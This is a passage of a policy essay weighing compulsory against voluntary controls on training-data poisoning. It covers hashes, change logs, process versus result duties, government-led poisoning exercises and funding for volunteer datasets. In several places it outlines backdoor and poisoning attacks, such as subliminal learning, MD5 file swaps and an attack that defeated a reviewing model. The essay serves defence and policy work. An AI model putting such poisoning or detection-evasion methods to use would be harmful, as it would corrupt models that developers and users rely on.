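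Poisoning harms developers too, which gives them some reason to adopt controls voluntarily. It can damage their reputations, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that a developer unable to remove a backdoor might have to restart its training run, at enormous cost. But these losses arise only if somebody discovers the poison and traces it to the developer, which is unlikely if the backdoor is well hidden. Even a developer that expected this to happen would weigh only its own losses and not everyone else's.

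Someone could also accept the premise but prefer lawsuits to regulation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that disclosure will not be enough and liability rules are needed where outsiders bear much of the harm and know little about its source. But liability for poisoning is hard to enforce because few victims could trace an injury to particular documents. A duty to keep change logs applies before anyone is hurt, and the logs would later help victims prove their claims.

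### What buyers cannot see

The economist George Akerlof described in 1970 how a market can fail when buyers can't judge quality. If buyers can't tell a sound used car from a bad one, they offer an average price, and owners of sound cars stop selling. A developer that spends heavily on protecting its data likewise has difficulty charging more for its model, because buyers can't judge how well the data was protected.

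Honest developers can try to solve this voluntarily by paying for an audit or publishing verified provenance records. These signals are valuable because they would be expensive for a careless competitor to fake. Making them compulsory could weaken the signal, since a certificate that every company holds shows buyers only that the company met the minimum.

Voluntary certificates work well for a buyer who bears the risk and has enough bargaining power to ask for one. They do less for bystanders, because a company that knows a model is poorly protected may still buy it if it is cheap and most of the harm would fall on other people.

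### Controls that can be checked

An auditor can alter a test file and see whether the training program rejects it, or attempt a forbidden write and see whether the system blocks it. These controls are not new. Lohn (2021), in *Poison in the Well*, a brief for the research centre CSET, observed that hashes were standard in other fields but that machine-learning libraries generally did not use them, so developers were often neglecting an adequate remedy. Some libraries that did use hashes relied on MD5, a hash function broken about 15 years earlier, which lets an attacker prepare a good file and a malicious file with the same hash. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, likewise warn that cost, limited capacity and the difficulty of fitting new tools into existing systems can delay security measures even when a technical fix exists.

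The premise is weaker for more sophisticated attacks. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique for detecting three of them. Phantom Transfer defeated a reviewing model that had information about how the attack worked. A second attack uses examples that contain neither the backdoor's trigger nor the misbehaviour, and the model learns the backdoor by generalising from them. In the third, subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from harmless-looking text written by another model built on the same base.

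A hash check is worth having even if it only stops swapped files. But nobody appears to have measured how much logs and approval by a second person reduce poisoning in practice. The case for them is based on how they work and on experience with ordinary software.

### The case for voluntary standards

Even if all three premises hold, compulsion makes sense only if too few companies would adopt the controls voluntarily and a rule would do more good than harm. Supporters of voluntary standards doubt that either condition is met.

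Opponents of compulsory controls argue that attacks and defences change faster than legislation. *Safeguarding AI*, Fatima's primer for the free-market think tank R Street, warns against "hindering innovation through excessive precaution" and calls for policymakers to provide resources and flexible frameworks, with extra help for new companies. Fatima also suggests that models trained on large, diverse datasets may be less prone to poisoning. The experiments by Souly and colleagues make this doubtful, but the concern about slow legislation does not depend on that claim.

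techUK (2024), a trade association for technology companies, told the British government that most members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code on AI security. If there was to be one, techUK wanted it to contain principles or recommendations and not prescriptive requirements.

Supporters also fear that paperwork will replace security. A company facing an inspection may assign its best engineers to document an old filter instead of building a better one. Managers can then treat a completed checklist as proof that the work is done. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) raises a related concern about fixed rules, comparing them to roadside barriers that need no further attention once installed, whereas AI needs continuing vigilance from the people who build it.

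#### What compliance costs

The third concern is that fixed costs favour large firms. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank that studied the proposed AI Act for the European Commission, estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. These figures cover all the procedures that a provider of high-risk AI needs, and data management is only a part of them. A company that already has such a system would pay less.

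At the upper figure, a new system would cost almost twice as much as developing an average AI system, which official EU estimates from 2021 put at about €170,000. For a company spending €100 million on a model, that would be a third of 1% of its spending on the model. The same estimates put the proposed data requirements at no more than €2,763 per system, so the main burden on a small firm is setting up an organisation that can comply. None of these figures covers the cost of protecting a frontier developer's pretraining data.

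According to the UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, the EU study calculated total compliance costs but left out the disproportionate effect on small firms, the costs passed on to consumers and the value of greater public trust. The concern about small firms is a good reason to give them exemptions and simpler duties, but not to exempt the largest developers, for whom these costs are trivial.

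#### How willing companies are

The UK's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) provides some evidence of opinion on voluntary standards, but does not establish whether they work. Of the 116 respondents who answered the question, 80% supported a voluntary code followed by a global standard and 11% opposed the plan. Some opponents thought a new standard unnecessary, while others wanted compulsory requirements immediately. The question did not offer a choice between a voluntary code and a binding one.

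The British government limited the detail in the code because it did not want to be prescriptive, and put practical advice in a separate guide. Only 45% of those asked thought the draft was detailed enough to improve security, and 32% thought it was not. In the same document, the government promised binding requirements for the few companies building the most powerful models, but Britain still has no such law.

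Voluntary codes can also fail. techUK noted that an earlier British code on the security of connected products had become law because too few companies followed it. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a voluntary standard, set a date for measuring adoption, and make the most useful parts compulsory if adoption is poor. The government would need to define poor adoption in advance, or companies could keep asking for more time.

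### Requiring a process or a result

A process duty requires a company to handle its data in a certain way, such as by logging every change and signing each approved dataset. A result duty requires the data itself to meet a standard, such as being free of poison. The objections to compulsion apply to both but are much stronger against the result duty.

| Objection | Duty to log write access and sign datasets | Duty to have no poisoned data |
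|---|---|---|
| Methods change quickly | Tools go out of date, but companies will still need to know who changed a file | A newly discovered attack can turn an apparently compliant dataset into an unlawful one |
| Paperwork can replace security | An inspector can test the controls by attempting a forbidden change | Nobody can verify the result, so the company's certificate is all an inspector has |
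| Fixed costs favour large firms | Software can do much of the work, though small firms still need someone to run it | The search grows with the dataset, and only a rich company could afford a serious attempt |

A calculation by Banerjee and Aarne shows how hard it would be to meet a result duty. They start with 250 poisoned documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens, and a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. An attacker would have to plant 1,000 times as much, about 287 million tokens, for enough to get through. That is still only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. Even with such an effective filter, a developer with a duty to have no poisoned data would be breaking the law. The calculation also assumes that the filter never discards clean text, which no real filter achieves.

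A result duty would also penalise developers that search for poison, because finding some would prove a breach. Under a process duty, the same discovery could show that the controls were working.

Scientific uncertainty affects the two duties differently. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes rules on what developers may do from rules on how they do it, much as food law distinguishes banning an ingredient from requiring a nutrition label. Limited evidence can justify delaying the first kind of rule, but it is a reason to adopt the second kind, which usually costs less and helps regulators learn about the risk. Because so few poisoning attacks are on record, logs and reports of planted documents would be valuable even if they only helped regulators learn.

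#### How specific a process duty should be

Coglianese and Crum favour compulsory regulation that requires companies to manage their own risks under continuing human oversight. They argue that regulators know too little about such varied and fast-changing technology to prescribe the details. They count the AI Act's rule on the statistical properties of training data among the fixed rules they distrust, though Article 10 also contains data-management duties that fit their approach quite well.

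The argument for letting companies design their own plans is persuasive about tools, because a law requiring MD5 would have kept a broken hash function in use. It is less persuasive about basic functions, because a company could decide not to record changes at all. A better rule would require every change to approved training data to be attributable to an account and detectable afterwards, and would leave the choice of software to technical standards that experts can update.

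A process duty still cannot guarantee security, particularly against planted pages, because a developer could log everything perfectly and train on whatever strangers had posted. Regulators can partly address this by requiring developers to test their filters with planted samples and report how many the filters catch. This measures how well a control performs without requiring anyone to certify a billion documents.

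*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues for much stronger compulsion. Rules would specify in advance what data developers may accumulate and use for training, and for what purposes. Before training, developers would have to disclose what they had collected, how they had kept it separate and which sources they had combined. National authorities would deal with breaches through oversight and licensing. The paper points out that data is easy to copy and hard to police, while the computing power for frontier training can be detected and measured.

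Measuring computing power could expose a large undeclared training run. As the paper acknowledges, it would not show what data the company used, so inspectors would also need signed records of the dataset. A licence that depended on such records might be workable for a few frontier developers. For everyone else, the delay and cost would be hard to justify given the current evidence about poisoning.

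### Government-led attempts to poison models

In a policy paper published by the think tank IAPS, Banerjee and Aarne prefer voluntary standards to mandatory audits, though they accept that market incentives alone are unlikely to produce the necessary research and engineering. They argue that voluntary standards would let companies choose protection suited to their own risks, and that government buyers could use the standards as a benchmark without regulation heavy enough to stifle innovation. Their four recommendations cover only the most advanced general-purpose models.

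The most distinctive proposal is a programme of government-led attacks. Intelligence agencies would try to break into developers' systems, while private machine-learning security firms would try to poison models. Banerjee and Aarne separate the tasks because few teams are good at both. Their precedent is Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on American military networks and infrastructure. The weak defences it exposed contributed to the eventual creation of US Cyber Command.

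Attackers would attempt the poisoning on copies of a developer's training systems, since corrupting a real run could waste millions of dollars. They would begin with full access and knowledge of the defences, then lose some of these advantages in each round. This would show how strong the defences must be for the developer to catch the attack. The detailed findings would be classified, and companies would share anonymised lessons.

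The proposal would begin with a voluntary pilot at one or two companies, and two or three more would join in the second year. By the third year, participation could become mandatory for frontier developers that hold large federal contracts or that the government designates as critical infrastructure. The proposal is least developed for pages planted to poison pretraining data. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure how to simulate these attacks, because the poison has to survive every later stage of training before anyone knows whether it worked.

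Their second recommendation is a voluntary NIST framework with three levels of protection. The lowest would defend against attackers with about ten experienced people and up to $1 million, the middle against about 100 people with $10 million, and the highest against 1,000 people working for years with close to $1 billion. The framework would cover both tampering and theft so that companies would not face competing standards. Buyers could require a specific level in their contracts, but a developer whose customers did not require one could ignore the framework.

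The other recommendations are an information-sharing centre and new research programmes. Officials in the centre would warn developers about hostile groups, and developers would report attacks to the government and one another. Three new research managers at the government's advanced research agencies would work on detecting poisoned models, securing the systems that train them and safely using models that are not fully trusted. Public research is easy to defend because it could produce a cheap, reliable control, which would weaken the main objection to making that control compulsory.

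Gekker and colleagues, who consulted more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, also give these ideas high priority. Their participants ranked information sharing second for importance and specifications for expert attack exercises second for cost-effectiveness. However, none of the ten areas they ranked most important is devoted to training data. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such exercises and audits.

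Progress on the information-sharing centre has been slow. In February 2026 an official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). CISA (2025) had already issued a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents. In July the White House announced a group that would bring together AI developers and essential services, but it would focus on software flaws found by AI, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). That is a different problem from poisoned data.

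Gaps in legal protection are another obstacle. Banerjee and Aarne want an explicit safe harbour because existing antitrust protections may not cover information about data poisoning. The Department of Homeland Security has set up a council for sharing information about threats to critical infrastructure, but Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the council lacks its predecessor's liability protections. Companies may send fewer candid reports as a result.

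### What became of CSET's 2021 proposals

Lohn's brief is about the datasets, models and software libraries that developers share publicly. Its ten recommendations are for the US government and rely more on research, expertise and money than on duties for private companies. The brief is still useful as a record of what policymakers could have done before large language models became widespread.

The government acted most clearly on detection research. Lohn found only one contest for detecting compromised pretrained models, TrojAI, which used simple image models at the time. Lohn wanted agencies to expand it, and its testers later added language models. TrojAI was already running when Lohn's brief appeared, so the brief may not have caused this expansion.

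Lohn also wanted supply-chain specialists across government, as well as official teams that would attack machine-learning systems to find weaknesses. The NSA now has an AI Security Center, which released the joint guidance of May 2025, according to HSToday's *NSA's AISC Releases Joint Guidance on the Risks and Best Practices*. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes the TRAINS group, in which several departments test models for national-security risks. TRAINS was still expanding in May 2026. The center and TRAINS partly match Lohn's recommendations, though testing a finished model is different from trying to poison its data.

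Other proposals have had no obvious public result. Lohn's brief recommended a repository of known-good datasets, models and libraries, or at least a list of the most critical ones with their hashes. It also called for grants to clean up shared resources and for international talks on which ones should be off-limits to attack. No public repository or dedicated grant programme for training data appears to exist. Banerjee and Aarne's later paper focuses on frontier companies and proposes neither a repository nor grants, although those companies also train on public data.

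### Datasets built by volunteers

Volunteer projects are a difficult case for compulsory controls because many companies may depend on unpaid work. Lohn gives two examples from ordinary software. A handful of volunteers maintained OpenSSL, an encryption tool, when a flaw in it left at least 44 of the 100 leading websites vulnerable in 2014. The volunteer behind Event-Stream, a library with two million downloads a week, grew tired of maintaining it and handed it to another volunteer, who altered it to steal Bitcoin.

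A similar handover could give an attacker control of a popular dataset. But a legal duty would not give an overworked curator more time. If curators faced fines for missing hashes or late checks, the easiest way to comply would be to take the dataset down. Copies would continue to circulate with nobody maintaining them.

The main duty should therefore fall on companies that train models for sale or for important internal uses. They choose the dataset, profit from it and can afford to check files against hashes. Commercial dataset suppliers should also have duties, since they are paid for their work. Hosting sites could reasonably compute a hash for each upload and tell users when a project changes hands, because they can automate both tasks for thousands of projects.

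The British code assigns some responsibilities to "data custodians", who set policies for data and manage it. The UK government adopted the term after respondents objected that "data controllers" already had a meaning in privacy law. It also added an end-of-life principle that covers transferring ownership of training data. The government acknowledged that some duties might not suit open-source projects. A volunteer can be a custodian in practice, so a compulsory code would need an explicit exemption or a very short list of duties.

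Putting the duty on developers leaves a gap, because no later check can recover what the original files looked like if the curator never recorded it. A developer might find another dataset, or run extra checks on the old one and record why it decided to use it. It could also pay the curator to rebuild the collection properly, but each developer would prefer somebody else to pay.

### Paying for maintained datasets

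Public money could solve that problem because one curator's work benefits everyone who uses the dataset. For example, a single set of reliable hashes can protect everyone who downloads images from a list of web addresses against swapped files, provided their download programs check the hashes.

A useful grant would pay for ongoing maintenance as well as the initial clean-up. The maintainers would sign each version, require two people to approve changes, replace broken links and vet anyone who takes over the project. For Wikipedia, a grant could fund a delayed snapshot that leaves out edits volunteers have recently undone. The grant agreement could require these controls without imposing them on every hobbyist who publishes data.

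Public subsidy would probably do more to secure datasets built by volunteers than a duty on curators would, because it would provide the time and skills that curators need to comply but may lack. But subsidising commercial suppliers would use public money for precautions that their customers should already be paying for.

A public repository has its own risks. Developers might trust it too readily, and a successful attack on it could reach all of them. Officials who decide which datasets are "known-good" could favour content they agree with. The maintainers should certify where the files came from, who changed them and which checks they passed, and leave users to judge the opinions in them. Several independent organisations could hold copies of the files' hashes, so that none could replace them unnoticed.

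The case for a compulsory process duty is strongest for a frontier developer's private web crawl and fine-tuning data, because the developer has ample resources and full control over write access. Funding would not protect the crawl or stop an employee from altering the fine-tuning data.
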